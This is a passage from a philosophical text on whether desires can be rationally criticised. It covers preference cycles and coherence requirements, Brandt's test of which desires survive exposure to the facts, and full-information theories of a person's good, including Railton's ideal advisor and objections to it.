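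This keeps transitivity from being empty without saying what anyone ought to care about. But it also means that critics can fault only people who admit that the difference doesn't matter to them. Someone whose preferences form a cycle may be tempted to invent a concern on the spot, and others may have good evidence that she did, for example if she never mentioned it before and ignores it in every other choice. But if she sincerely cares about which alternatives she turned down, her preferences aren't mistaken by her own standards, however odd they look. This seems to be the right result for a theory that aims only to correct people by their own standards.

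### Several ways out of one cycle

Suppose the applicant admits that her three preferences form a cycle and wants to get rid of it. She can do so by reversing any one of them.

| Preference she reverses | Her new ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| C over A | Full professor, associate professor, assistant professor |
| A over B | Associate professor, assistant professor, full professor |
| B over C | Assistant professor, full professor, associate professor |

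Each job comes first in one of these rankings. All three rankings are transitive, so requiring transitivity doesn't settle which one she should adopt. Carlsmith points out that the money she stands to lose doesn't settle it either. Staying with A goes against her preference for C over A, and stopping at either of the other jobs goes against a different preference. She may care more about each of these preferences than about a few dollars. He adds that tossing a coin would be less arbitrary, but she would still have to give up something she cares about.

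One rule is to give up the weakest preference. Suppose she would pay at most $50 to have A rather than B, $100 to have B rather than C, and $400 to have C rather than A. Under this rule, she would drop her preference for A over B, which makes B, the associate professorship, her first choice. This might be good advice, but coherence doesn't require it. If her strongest preference came from a passing panic about money, she could reasonably want to give up that one instead.

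A rule that she change as little as possible could also exclude the ranking she finds most convincing. Suppose she thinks it over and decides that only the salary matters. Her ranking will then be assistant, associate, full professor. To reach it she must reverse two preferences, A over B and B over C, which the rule would forbid.

Means-end inconsistency can also be resolved in more than one way. The woman who intends to run the marathon can start training, give up the marathon, or find out that she was wrong about needing to train. If she would hate every week of the training, giving up the marathon may be the better correction. To see that, she has to compare how much she wants to run with how much she wants to avoid training, because noticing the inconsistency only shows her that something has to change.

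### Wanting not to want something

A smoker who wants a cigarette but would prefer not to want it has a higher-order desire, which is a desire about another desire. People often assume that this higher-order desire shows what she really wants. Under some theories of correction, an improved version of her would not have the craving, because she wishes it gone.

Her two desires don't break any of the three conditions. One is about smoking and the other is about her own state of mind, and she could satisfy both by smoking this cigarette and then taking a drug that ended her cravings. Gustafsson argues that a second-order preference for sticking to one's plans belongs in a person's overall ranking of outcomes, along with everything else they care about. If we treat the smoker's second-order desire the same way, she might rank abstaining without a craving first, smoking second, and abstaining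 with a craving last. This ranking is coherent, but her first choice isn't available tonight.

So if the higher-order desire should prevail, there must be some reason other than coherence, and often there are plenty. The smoker wants to live a long time, breathe easily and save money, and she wants to lose the craving because it gets in the way of all three. The conflict is then mostly between two ordinary desires, to smoke and to be healthy. If she had none of these other concerns and merely disliked being a person who craves tobacco, it would be much less clear why her dislike should prevail over her craving.

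Sometimes the higher-order desire is the one to give up. A man who grew up believing that dancing is sinful may love to dance and wish he didn't. If he stops believing in sin, that wish may disappear while his love of dancing remains. There is also no highest level of desire that could settle such conflicts, since even while he still believes in sin, he might wish that he minded his dancing less.

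A more plausible defence of higher-order desires is that people tend to form them by considering many of their desires together. The wish to be free of a craving, for example, often reflects a concern for the future that the craving does not. But this is a reason to trust any desire that comes from wide reflection, whether or not it is about another desire. A wish to be rid of a desire can be as thoughtless as the desire itself, as when a teenager is suddenly ashamed of liking a song and wishes he didn't, because his friends laughed at it.

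### Whether there is any reason to be coherent

Even if the three conditions correctly define coherence, people may not have a reason to be coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes whether an attitude fits with a person's other attitudes from whether she has reason to hold it. A man who intends to poison his uncle and believes that he must first buy arsenic would be more coherent if he intended to buy it, but it would be strange to say that he therefore has a reason to buy it.

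Kolodny (2008), in *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?*, calls it a myth that we are required to be formally coherent as such. He had already argued in *Why be rational?* (2005) that there is no general reason to do what rationality requires, partly because such a reason might allow "bootstrapping". If the man had a reason to be means-end consistent, and consistency required buying arsenic whenever he intended the poisoning, he could give himself a reason to buy arsenic just by forming the intention. A common reply is that the requirement has "wide scope", meaning that it only rules out intending the poisoning without buying the arsenic, so he can comply by dropping the murder. Kolodny denies that all the requirements of rationality have this form. He also finds it unclear what a reason to be rational could be, and says that people don't usually treat the requirements as reasons when they deliberate.

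On Kolodny's account, the pressure people feel to be coherent comes from their beliefs about reasons. A marathon runner, for example, feels that she must train because she believes she has good reason to run and sees that running requires training. Lee (2022) notes in *The Real Myth of Coherence* that Kolodny accepts requirements to hold the attitudes one believes one has reason to hold. But he denies that there is always a reason to satisfy them. Broome takes the other side, but according to Daoust, philosophers like him are convinced that coherence requirements have authority and cannot find a satisfactory argument for it.

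Subjectivists can accept much of Kolodny's view. If wanting to run a marathon gives the woman a reason to run it, it also gives her a reason to train, and she doesn't need a further reason to be consistent. Kolodny's view is harder for error theorists about reasons to accept. If the pressure to be consistent comes from beliefs about reasons, and all those beliefs are false, then the pressure rests on a mistake, although she will still miss the marathon if she doesn't train.

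This answer doesn't extend easily to cycles, where each of the conflicting preferences has as good a claim as the others. Carlsmith gives an argument against cycles that doesn't depend on anyone being exploited. Suppose a woman prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. One lottery ticket gives her an even chance of apples or pears, and another gives her an even chance of oranges or grapes. If she compares the tickets by matching equally likely prizes, she prefers the first, because apples beat oranges and pears beat grapes. But she also prefers the second, because oranges beat pears and grapes beat apples, and she can't act on both preferences. She could keep her cyclic preferences about fruit by giving up this way of comparing lotteries, but she would lose a natural method of making decisions.

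Carlsmith rejects the idea that coherence matters because people happen to like it. Such a liking would be one preference among many, and it would often lose to things people care about more, such as preventing suffering. In a second essay, Carlsmith argues that looking for contradictions shows people what they can be and what they are. For example, nobody can always give everyone equal consideration and also be especially helpful to their friends. Someone who intends to do both, and believes she does, is mistaken about herself and can't decide whether she approves of how she actually treats people.

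That gives most people a reason to look for contradictions in their values, since most people care about what they are doing to others. It applies less well to cycles. The job applicant's three preferences describe a policy she can follow as long as the dean shows her only two contracts at a time, and she may understand it perfectly. If he shows her all three at once, she will prefer another contract to whichever one she chooses.

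## Brandt's test of which desires survive exposure to the facts

Hume predicted that a passion gives way once a person sees the error behind it, but his only evidence was the man who stops longing for a fruit. Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, looked for better evidence in the psychology of learning. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he used it to build a test for intrinsic desires, which Hubin thinks no fact can discredit. A desire passes the test if the person would still have it after thinking about the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly.

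### The procedure

Brandt called this process cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, warns that the name is misleading, because Brandt didn't mean any actual treatment or the clinical school with a similar name. A person, without a therapist, repeatedly brings to mind the information that bears on a desire or aversion, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments, and the desire or aversion either holds up or fades.

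According to *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, Brandt's test uses all the relevant information that the science of the person's own time could in principle provide. It excludes facts that nobody could discover at that time, such as an allergy that can't yet be detected. Don Loeb has objected that a person's good may depend on more information than they could take in.

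To represent the facts vividly, the person must be alert, imagine them in detail and have no doubt that they are true. Most smokers know that smoking causes lung cancer, but few have spent much time imagining what it is like to have it. Repetition matters because desires weaken gradually, according to the theory of learning that Brandt used. It may also help because people can't keep every feature of their options equally in mind at once. Piper reports in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that Brandt admitted this limit and accepted that people therefore always fall short of ideal rationality. The timing presumably matters because a thought does most to weaken a desire when the two occur together, so a smoker who thinks about cancer on the bus may be just as eager for a cigarette later in the bar.

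Brandt excluded several things that real therapists use, including the prestige of an authority, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. He feared they would bring in somebody's values. If a doctor the smoker admires calls smoking a filthy habit, the smoker may lose his craving because he wants the doctor's approval, whatever the facts about tobacco. Brandt meant to define "good" by the outcome of the process, so he couldn't let anyone's opinion about what is good influence that outcome.

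### "Rational" and "good"

In Brandt's sense, a desire is rational if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy or if the therapy would produce it, and irrational if it would not survive. A person can therefore have an irrational desire without ever undergoing the therapy. In an earlier paper, Brandt explained that by calling a desire "rational" he meant only that it is not irrational to have it, so someone who lacks the desire may not be making a mistake either.

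Hubin explains that Brandt called an action rational "to a first approximation" if it is roughly what the person would do with their present desires and the best beliefs they could have. It is fully rational if it is what they would do with those beliefs and rational desires. When Ron learns the truth about the two drugs and asks for drug A, he acts rationally to a first approximation. Whether he acts fully rationally also depends on whether his wish to keep his hearing would survive the test.

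Brandt then offered "rationally desired" as a replacement for "good". He claimed that people could use it to make every important point they make with "good", and some points about desires that "good" can't express. "A quiet life would be good for Ann" becomes, roughly, "Ann would want a quiet life for its own sake after cognitive psychotherapy". That is a claim about Ann's psychology, and it can be true even if nothing is objectively valuable.

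Sennett doubts that the replacement keeps the full meaning of moral words. R. M. Hare had argued that these words prescribe as well as describe, and a prediction about what Ann would want doesn't obviously prescribe anything. Brandt held that the word "rational" also recommends. Hubin reports that Brandt gave people two further reasons to care about the result. Irrational desires tend to make people less happy, and people suffer a kind of inner discord when they have them. Brandt conceded that this argument doesn't work on anyone who cares about neither happiness nor avoiding such discord.

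### How desires form and fade

Brandt took his account of learning mainly from the theory of conditioning. Piper lists three processes. In classical conditioning, something neutral becomes attractive because it regularly accompanies something pleasant. A child whose grandmother bakes whenever it rains may grow up fond of rain. In what Brandt called direct conditioning, an unpleasant experience repeatedly accompanies the thought of something pleasant, until the person becomes averse to that thing. In stimulus generalization, a liking for one thing spreads to others, most strongly to those that most resemble it.

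People can also unlearn a desire in three ways. In counterconditioning, an unpleasant experience replaces the pleasant one. In inhibition, which psychologists usually call extinction, the pleasant experience stops and the attraction gradually disappears. If the grandmother gives up baking, the child may eventually feel nothing about rain. In discrimination, people remind themselves how a thing differs from others that resemble it. Piper considers discrimination the most important of the three for Brandt's argument, and it is certainly the easiest to practise by thinking alone.

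Brandt identified four kinds of mistaken desire, one of which rests on false beliefs. In Piper's example, someone wants to become a stockbroker because he thinks this will satisfy his parents' wish for his lifelong financial security, then discovers that they care more about his happiness. Hume could have explained this case, since the desire is instrumental. To go further than Hume, Brandt needs a version in which the man has come to want the career for its own sake, but learning the truth about his parents would still weaken that desire.

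Other desires come from advertising or the surrounding culture, without any experience of the thing itself. A man may have an aversion to a low-prestige job that he would find quite satisfying. People also generalize from untypical examples, as when someone avoids all dogs because one dog bit him. Severe deprivation early in life can produce exaggerated desires. A childhood of poverty may lead to a drive to accumulate wealth, and a childhood of neglect to a drive for recognition.

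### A woman who cannot stop saving

Suppose Maria grew up poor, with parents who stopped quarrelling only when they had money. She is now a dentist with a good pension and large savings, and she works most Saturdays to save more.

Maria must first find out whether her desire is intrinsic, which for Brandt means that it would persist if she stopped thinking about its probable consequences. She tries to forget what the money could buy or protect her from, and finds that she still wants the balance to grow.

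Next she gathers the available information. Her savings would support her past the age of a hundred. Working Saturdays for another year would not change any of her plans. She learned to want money when having it kept the peace at home, and she now lives alone.

Whenever she is about to agree to a Saturday shift, she pictures all this in detail. She practices discrimination by thinking about how the tin differs from her bank account. She imagines an afternoon with her sister as vividly as the satisfaction of seeing the balance rise, because Brandt wanted people to keep the alternatives in mind as equally as they can. She does this when she is well rested, and nobody praises or scolds her.

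Suppose that after some months Maria has only a mild pleasure in bank statements left. Brandt counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that the process would diminish it, so most of her original desire was irrational, and the remaining pleasure is rational. If she has also begun to want those afternoons with her sister for their own sake, that new desire is rational too.

But Piper doubts that people who grew up poor would lose their desire for wealth by reflecting on that poverty. Reflection might even strengthen the desire by giving them a reason to congratulate themselves, or the desire might be too deep in their character to remove.

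### Desires too deep to shift

If Maria's desire didn't weaken, Brandt would have to call it rational, even though it came from the same childhood. He wrote that people learn some desires so firmly at an early age that nothing will extinguish them. He admitted it might be surprising that these are rational by his definition.

Sennett thinks it is a serious mistake to call a desire rational because it survives exposure to the facts. He describes an alcoholic who can't control his drinking even when he loses his family, his job and his friends. If the facts can't shift the man's craving, it is rational by Brandt's test. A defender of Brandt might say that the man has never fully appreciated the facts, but Sennett calls this speculation at best. This defense would also make the test useless, because one could say the same about any desire that survived.

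Brandt could reply that a rational craving need not make the drinking rational. The man's desires for his family and his work would presumably also survive the test, and together they may outweigh the craving. But if he would still drink with the facts vividly in mind, Brandt has to call the drinking fully rational.

Sennett suggests instead calling a desire irrational if cognitive psychotherapy changes it, rational if the therapy creates or strengthens it, and neither otherwise. The alcoholic's craving would then no longer count as rational. But the wish to avoid pain probably wouldn't either, since thinking about pain is unlikely to strengthen that wish. If "good" still meant "rationally desired", relief from pain would no longer count as good, so Brandt would also need a new definition of "good".

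According to Sennett, Norman Daniels complained in "Can Cognitive Psychotherapy Reconcile Reason and Desire?" (1983) that Brandt's process leaves some mistaken desires in place and that Brandt allowed nothing more powerful, such as expert therapy, drugs, or reward and punishment. Daniels suggested using more powerful techniques on clearly mistaken desires. Most people would approve of a drug that ended the alcoholic's craving. But someone has to decide beforehand which desires are clearly mistaken, and Brandt's only standard was whether the facts would weaken them. The alcoholic himself might decide that his craving is mistaken because he wants his family back, but then he is judging it by his other desires, and Brandt's test adds nothing.

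### Whether almost every desire would fail

Brandt also worried that his test might count too many desires as irrational. People acquire their desires through accidental associations, and everything they want differs in some way from whatever first made them want it. If a desire is irrational whenever learning to discriminate between the two could conceivably weaken it, nearly all learned desires are irrational. His examples included a liking for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother. He answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection would actually diminish it.

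Piper seems wrong to object that "would actually diminish" is no better than "could conceivably diminish", since both phrases concern imagined circumstances. We can conceive of a wine glass bouncing when dropped on a stone floor, but it would actually break. Similarly, there may be a fact about whether Maria's affection for her mother would survive learning how it began, and it very probably would.

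Piper's argument about how anyone could know which desires would survive is stronger. A strict empiricist would have to wait and see what happened to each desire, but Brandt wanted to say in advance that benevolent desires are rational. The psychology of his time was too general to predict which of a particular person's desires would last.

### Which facts are relevant

Brandt asked people to consider the relevant information, but Piper finds his account of relevance circular because it defines relevant information as information that affects the desire, and then says that relevant information will affect the desire. If someone who longs to drink themselves into oblivion reads in *The New England Journal of Medicine* what alcohol does to the liver, and the longing doesn't change, then by Brandt's definition the article is irrelevant to whether the longing is rational, even if it seems relevant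 to everyone else.

Brandt could avoid the circle by dropping the word "relevant" and asking what would happen if the person considered all the available information, since facts with no effect would make no difference. The drinker could still dismiss the article, but a subjectivist may find that less troubling than Piper does. If the drinker wants to see his grandchildren grow up, that desire makes the state of his liver matter and gives him an ordinary instrumental reason to stop. If he wants nothing that a damaged liver would prevent, it is hard to say what he has overlooked without claiming that health is valuable regardless of what he wants.

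A harder problem is that learning facts may change a desire even when the facts are irrelevant to it. Hubin imagines that vivid awareness of all the facts produces an electrochemical state in the brain that causes bizarre new desires or destroys the capacity to desire anything. By Brandt's definition, the person's original desires would be irrational and the bizarre ones rational.

### Vivid facts that disgust or corrupt

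More ordinary cases have the same structure. Hubin wants tripe for dinner, but the desire wouldn't survive repeated, vivid thoughts of where tripe comes from. He sees no reason why this should count against eating it. Someone's wish to spend their life with a partner might not survive knowing every thought the partner has ever had. If they will never know those thoughts, it is unclear why the wish is a mistake. In both cases the desire would disappear because the person is squeamish or insecure, and Hubin sees no reason to expect the process to remove those weaknesses instead of the desire.

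Allan Gibbard pressed this objection in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), arguing that vivid attention to true facts can corrupt or disgust people without making them wiser. An official might stay honest partly by not thinking much about what a bribe would buy. If she spent enough evenings picturing a house by the sea that a bribe could buy, she might start to want the bribe more than she wanted to be honest, without having learned anything new about bribery.

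Brandt's demand for equal vividness deals with some of these cases. Hubin remarks that a desire for children might not survive repeatedly thinking about dirty nappies and sleepless nights, but a fair exercise would also include the pleasures of having children. The official would have to picture the people her decision cheated as well as the house. Equal vividness doesn't solve the tripe case, though, because the diner may imagine the taste as clearly as the cow's stomach and still be disgusted. David Velleman had already argued in 1988 that the outcome also depends on how the facts are represented.

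Hubin concludes that Brandt should have asked whether a desire should survive the facts, not whether it would. That question has a clear answer for instrumental desires, such as the investor's wish to buy Megamotors shares. But Hubin offers no standard for intrinsic desires, because he thinks nobody can give reasons for them. Anyone who says the official's honesty should have survived has to appeal to something else she cares about, or to a value that doesn't depend on her.

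### Health and rationality

Piper argues that Brandt's test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational ones from irrational ones. In one of Piper's examples, an adult who associated condensed milk with comfort in infancy craves it so much that he neglects friendship and affection. In another, a child who learned to connect play with punishment becomes a joyless adult with an aversion to relaxation and humour. Most people would be glad to lose either attitude, but that doesn't make it a mistake in reasoning.

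Piper thinks Brandt would call the aversion to play irrational because it falsely presupposes that play generally leads to punishment. If the adult believes this, even dimly, she has a false belief, which Hume's account already covers. If she doesn't believe it and simply feels uneasy at parties, there is no false belief to correct. Learning the facts may still relieve her unease, but that would be a treatment rather than a correction.

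Sennett also points out that drugs, behaviour modification and psychoanalysis can change desires too. If Brandt may conclude from the effect of facts that desires are open to rational criticism, a behaviourist could equally conclude from the effect of conditioning that they are simply conditioned responses, and someone who treats patients with drugs could conclude that they are essentially reactions of neurons. Sennett thinks beliefs are different, because evidence is part of how people normally form them, while a drug can alter a belief only by disrupting that process. Brandt would need to show that facts play a similar part in the normal development of intrinsic desires.

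One could try to supply this by saying that a desire survives because the person recognizes it as rational. Piper calls this the "elite" interpretation of the test, and regrets that Brandt instead chose what Piper calls the "democratic" interpretation, on which a desire is rational if it survives for any reason at all. But the elite interpretation requires the desire to have some feature, besides its survival, that the person can recognize as making it rational. Those who deny objective value will struggle to say what that feature could be when the desire is intrinsic, so they have good reason to side with Brandt.

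### Values inside the procedure

Brandt's procedure may not be as free of values as he intended. Piper notes that it favours thought over intuition and emotion, and self-scrutiny over spontaneity. Someone who trusts first impulses could ask why the desires that remain after months of analysis should be called "rational". Piper doesn't regard this as a fatal objection, because anyone engaged in rational discussion has to value such skills to some degree.

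Sennett questions Brandt's choice of which aids may accompany the facts. Brandt banned relaxation but required vividness, repetition and good timing, although people don't normally need to repeat a fact to themselves on the right occasions to believe it. Sennett concedes that the required aids may be less objectionable than the banned ones, since they don't seem to depend on anyone's prior values. But many of the therapies that Brandt cited as evidence combined information with relaxation, so their success doesn't show that information works by itself.

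Brandt wanted ethics to rest on facts and logic alone, and he also wanted a moral code to appeal to people's actual or rational desires. Daniels also argued that Brandt could not consistently hold to both, which Sennett considers Daniels's main objection. The two aims might conflict if, for example, a society teaches its daughters from infancy to want obedience for its own sake. That desire may survive any number of facts, and a code that appeals to it would then rest partly on the values of the people who raised the daughters.

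### Later psychology

Daniels suspected that Brandt had relied on only a fragment of an adequate theory of learning, and later research supports his suspicion. Therapists use extinction successfully against phobias, but their patients usually confront the thing they fear and find that the expected harm doesn't come, which is different from just reflecting. Extinguished responses also often return after some time or in a new setting, so many psychologists think that extinction adds new learning without erasing the old association.

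Other findings are more favorable to Brandt. People's beliefs about a thing can directly change how much they like it, without any gradual unlearning. Information can therefore change what people like as well as their choice of means, though false information can do so too.

Brandt defined a rational desire as one that would survive exposure to the facts, but extinguished responses can return, so he needed to say how long a desire must survive. Suppose Maria's desire to save fades in the spring and comes back in the autumn, when her practice loses some patients, though her savings are as ample as before. She could repeat the exercise, and the desire might fade and return again.

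## What a fully informed version of a person would want for them

Brandt's test counts a craving as rational if no fact could shift it. Other philosophers have asked what a person would prefer overall if they knew all the relevant facts. A fully informed alcoholic might still crave alcohol but prefer overall to stop drinking. Philosophers call a theory that defines a person's good in this way a full information account. Harsanyi's theory of informed preferences is an example.

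### Mill, Sidgwick and Rawls

An early version appears in John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861). Mill held that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all of the people who have experienced both, the "competent judges", decidedly prefer it, apart from any feeling that they morally ought to. Sobel adapts this into a test for a single person. If she is fully acquainted with two options and intrinsically prefers one, moral considerations aside, that option does more for her well-being, whatever its other properties. By this test, if a woman who has lived in both a city and a village prefers the village for its own sake, village life is better for her, even if it is less pleasant.

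In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's future good on the whole as what he would now desire and seek on the whole if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course of conduct open to him and adequately realized them in imagination. Sidgwick suspected that "good" also carries a demand of reason, which this definition leaves out.

John Rawls applied the idea to whole lives in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He held that a plan of life is rational for someone if it meets two conditions. It must satisfy certain principles of rational choice, such as taking effective means to one's ends. It must also be the plan he would choose from those that satisfy these principles, after careful reflection and with full awareness of the relevant facts and the consequences. His good depends on that plan. Rawls accepted that if a clever man really wanted nothing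 but to count blades of grass in parks, doing so would be good for him.

### The conditional fallacy

Asking what someone would want for herself if she knew everything is the simplest way to apply these definitions, but it gives the wrong answer when she needs information. A lost hiker who knew everything would not want a map, so this test implies that a map is no good to the actual hiker. For the same reason, it implies that getting a second opinion or going to school is never good for anyone.

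Robert Shope named this mistake the conditional fallacy in 1978. It is the mistake of defining something by what would be true under a certain condition, when meeting that condition would change the thing being defined. The hiker, for example, would no longer need a map if she were omniscient.

Desires for things other than information raise the same problem. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an uneducated labourer whose informed self loves proving difficult theorems. That self's wish to spend the evening on a proof has little bearing on what would make a good evening for the labourer. Similarly, an informed self who has tasted many fine wines may want an expensive bottle that the actual person wouldn't appreciate.

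### Railton's advisor

Peter Railton, an American philosopher, avoided these results by treating the informed self as an advisor. He gave two versions of the formula in 1986. Shemmer quotes the one from *Facts and Values*, on which a person's good is what he would want himself to want, or to pursue, if he contemplated his present situation while fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances, and free of cognitive error and lapses of instrumental rationality.

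Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, builds the advisor from an actual person, A. He gives A unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with full knowledge of his own body, mind, abilities, circumstances and history, and of the laws of nature that bear on them. The result is A+, who also makes no mistakes about means and ends. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances. A+ already knows everything, so he wants no more information for himself, but he can still want to be curious if he has to live as A.

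In the last part of the formula, Railton means that A+ uses everything he knows to decide how he would like to be motivated if he had to take A's place. A+ is not in A's condition when he decides, because he would then be as ignorant as A and would want the same things.

*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a blog post, describes Railton's formula as designed to escape the conditional fallacy and asks whether it succeeds. The formula works for the hiker, whose informed self would want her to want a map. It works less well for an insomniac who would fall asleep if she stopped wanting to. Her informed self may want her not to want or seek sleep, even though sleep would be good for her. A defender could instead ask what her informed self would want to happen to her, which gives the right answer here and keeps the informed self as the advisor.

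### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Railton's main example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country. He wants to settle his stomach, and he craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, because people often can't tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make his stomach and his dehydration worse. Clear fluids would soon help and even relieve some of his homesickness.

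Lonnie-Plus knows all this. He also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find the clear fluids and how Lonnie would feel if he stayed dehydrated. Taking everything into account, he would want to want clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place. Railton says Lonnie therefore has an "objective interest" in drinking them, and defines what is good for a person as whatever would satisfy such an interest.

The milk case is weak evidence that an ideal advisor is needed, because Lonnie already wants his stomach to settle. Correcting his belief about milk would be enough, as it was for Ron and his pneumonia. The advisor makes a difference only if a person's intrinsic desires may change too, which Railton allows. He also allows that some people may be made in such a way that cruel or philistine things are good for them. He would rather call such things immoral or ugly than deny that they could be part of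 anyone's good.

### The facts underneath the verdict

Railton thought that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about him and his surroundings, not because Lonnie-Plus would want them. These facts include Lonnie's dehydration, his present tastes, his ability to acquire new ones and the drinks available nearby. Lonnie-Plus wants what he wants because he knows them. Railton called such underlying facts the "reduction basis" and compared wanting something to finding sugar sweet. Sugar tastes sweet to people because of its chemistry and the way their tongues and brains work, and a person likewise wants things because of facts about the person, the thing and the surroundings.

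An analogy from physics illustrates the order of explanation. Suppose someone with perfect knowledge of a uranium sample would be one-fifth confident that it will decay at a certain rate. He would have that confidence because the physical probability is one-fifth, and his confidence doesn't determine the probability.

Railton calls Lonnie's interest in the fluids objective because Lonnie can be wrong about it, as he can be wrong about his weight. This doesn't give the fluids objective value as error theorists understand it. Railton says that the value he has in mind exists only because humans do, and that a complete moral sceptic could accept it.

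The analogy is imperfect because a uranium atom has its probability of decay whether or not anyone could form a belief about it. Lonnie's dehydration bears on his good and his blood type, say, does not, but if nothing is objectively valuable, it is hard to see what could distinguish the two except that he would care about dehydration if he understood it. So the advisor's reactions seem to be more than evidence of Lonnie's interests, because without them nothing would make some facts about him count as his interests.

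### Learning what is good for you

Railton also wanted to show that interests help explain what people do. In his continuation of the story, Lonnie has no ideal information. He drinks the milk and feels much worse. Then he notices a sign for 7-Up in a shop window, buys a lukewarm bottle because it reminds him of home, and goes back for more. By morning he feels better. After several trips like this, he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill and to dislike milk, though he may never learn that he was dehydrated.

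Railton describes a wants/interests mechanism, by which people tend to keep the wants that lead to satisfying results and lose the others, often without reflecting on it. He argues that humans could not have survived unless their wants had adapted to their basic needs in some such way. He also expects the mechanism to work for subtler interests, as when a student takes courses in both mathematics and philosophy and finds that philosophy suits her better.

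He compares Lonnie with Tad, another dehydrated traveller, who wants clear fluids from the start and soon recovers. Both men drank what they wanted, but only Tad wanted what was in his interest. Lonnie might have been as sure that milk was good for him as Tad was about clear fluids, so their beliefs about their interests can't explain why they felt different afterwards.

But the mechanism can also reinforce wants that are bad for a person. A man who finds that a morning drink cures his hangover gets the same kind of reward as Lonnie, and may end up an alcoholic. Railton concedes that wants can differ from interests by any amount, and that people often never notice some of their most basic interests. Customs pass on what earlier generations learned, but they can also instil harmful wants. Railton expects the mechanism to work best where trial and error is easy, which would explain why people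 agree more about food and rest than about careers.

### A music festival

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, points out that clear fluids are good for Lonnie only as a means to health, and tests Railton's theory on something good for its own sake. In Zhuang's example, David, like Lonnie, is miserable abroad. He wants to turn on the radio, which has only boring news, and doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. Listening to music is intrinsically good for David, though not for everyone. Zhuang asks how anyone could work out that David-Plus, the fully informed version of David, would want David to go to the festival.

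Zhuang thinks that if only David-Plus could tell, the theory rests on unexplained personal desires and may be circular. If we can tell because David is already a music fan, then what is good for him depends on his present state of mind, and the theory can't explain why music would be good for someone who has never heard any. If we can tell only because David-Plus would become a fan, Zhuang doubts that this gives the actual David any reason, since he may feel nothing for music.

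The charge of circularity seems mistaken. There can be a fact about what David-Plus would want even if nobody else can discover it, and the theory refers to what he would want, not what he would judge to be good. Railton requires only that David's interests not depend on what David believes about them, so they can still depend on other parts of his psychology.

The David who feels nothing for music is a harder case, but Railton's formula can handle it. David-Plus has to consider living as David, with David's tastes and his limited ability to acquire new ones. He has little reason to want to go, if he were in David's position, when David would be bored all evening. But if the second song would captivate David, his present indifference is no better an objection to going than indifference to pineapple is from someone who has never tasted it.

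### Lewis on desiring to desire

In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) gave an account of value rather than of a person's good. He defined a value as anything of the right kind that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* that Lewis took valuing a thing to be desiring to desire it, and ideal conditions to be full imaginative acquaintance with it. So solitude is a value if people who vividly and accurately imagined a solitary life would want to want it. A smoker who wishes her craving gone does not value smoking on this account, because she desires to smoke but does not want to have that desire.

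Both philosophers refer to desires about desires, but Lewis's ideal conditions change the person much less. Railton's advisor knows everything about A and his world, while Lewis requires a person to imagine the thing in question fully. Someone who knows no Greek can imagine being fluent in it and still want to want to learn it, so Lewis mostly doesn't need a separate advisor.

People who imagine the same thing equally well may still react differently. Lewis therefore had to say whose dispositions count as "ours", and according to Nolan the answer may depend on how widely people share the disposition. In the extreme case, someone who calls solitude valuable speaks only for himself. Lewis classed his theory as subjective because it analyses value in terms of attitudes, but he denied that whatever people think about value is automatically true. He also denied that different things would have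 been values if people had had different dispositions, though he admitted that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying this.

### How the advisor decides

If we take the informed self's advice instead of copying his desires, he has to adapt what he wants to the life of someone quite unlike him. Shemmer argues that Railton gives him no standard for doing so.

A fully informed person's desires about his actual self don't by themselves show what is good for that self. A man may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but that shows only what suits the man, not what is good for the neighbour. If an informed self wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, we should conclude that he perversely wanted his actual self to suffer, not that hard work was good for that self.

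Making the advisor benevolent to solve this problem would make the theory circular, because being benevolent towards someone means aiming at their well-being, which is what the theory was meant to define. Shemmer finds the same circularity in the suggestion that the advisor should want for the actual person whatever he wants for himself, except the things that person wouldn't enjoy.

In a note in *Reply to John Skorupski*, Railton (2008) had already proposed a different test, which is what A+ would want to want if he were in A's shoes, "stuck with living the rest of A's life". The note rejects both what A+ desires A to want and what A+ would want if he had A's good at heart. Railton's test solves the problem of the perverse advisor, because he would be imposing the hard work on himself. The advisor doesn't need to be benevolent either, since ordinary concern for his own future is enough.

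This doesn't solve the problem of an informed self who has acquired new ideals. In another of Shemmer's examples, the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. He may sincerely hope that he would want to pray if he had to live as his old self. The old self might reasonably reply that this hope reflects the convert's ideals, not his own.

### Four readings of the formula

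Shemmer imposes three requirements to find out what an advisor could sensibly want. The advice must be reasonable. It must respect the actual person's autonomy, at least to the extent that the advisor could in principle justify the advice to that person or to someone he has good reason to trust. It must also give a determinate answer. Shemmer then tries four readings of Railton.

On the simplest reading, something is good for me if my informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. Suppose I am about to drink what I think is gin but is really bitter lemonade, which I dislike. My informed self would have to want my desire for the drink to vanish suddenly, with nothing in my mind to explain the change. Shemmer thinks it would be crazy to wish this on anyone except to prevent something worse, so the informed self would nearly always want me to keep the desires I have. He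 therefore rejects this reading.

This argument is too quick. A mother who sees her son reach for the wrong glass can wish that he wanted the other one without any view of how his mind should change. Shemmer answers that the theory defines a person's good by a psychological process, so the process has to make sense in its own right. But Railton's formula also mentions what the person is to seek or pursue, and a person's informed self can want them to put the glass down without wanting a gap in their mental life.

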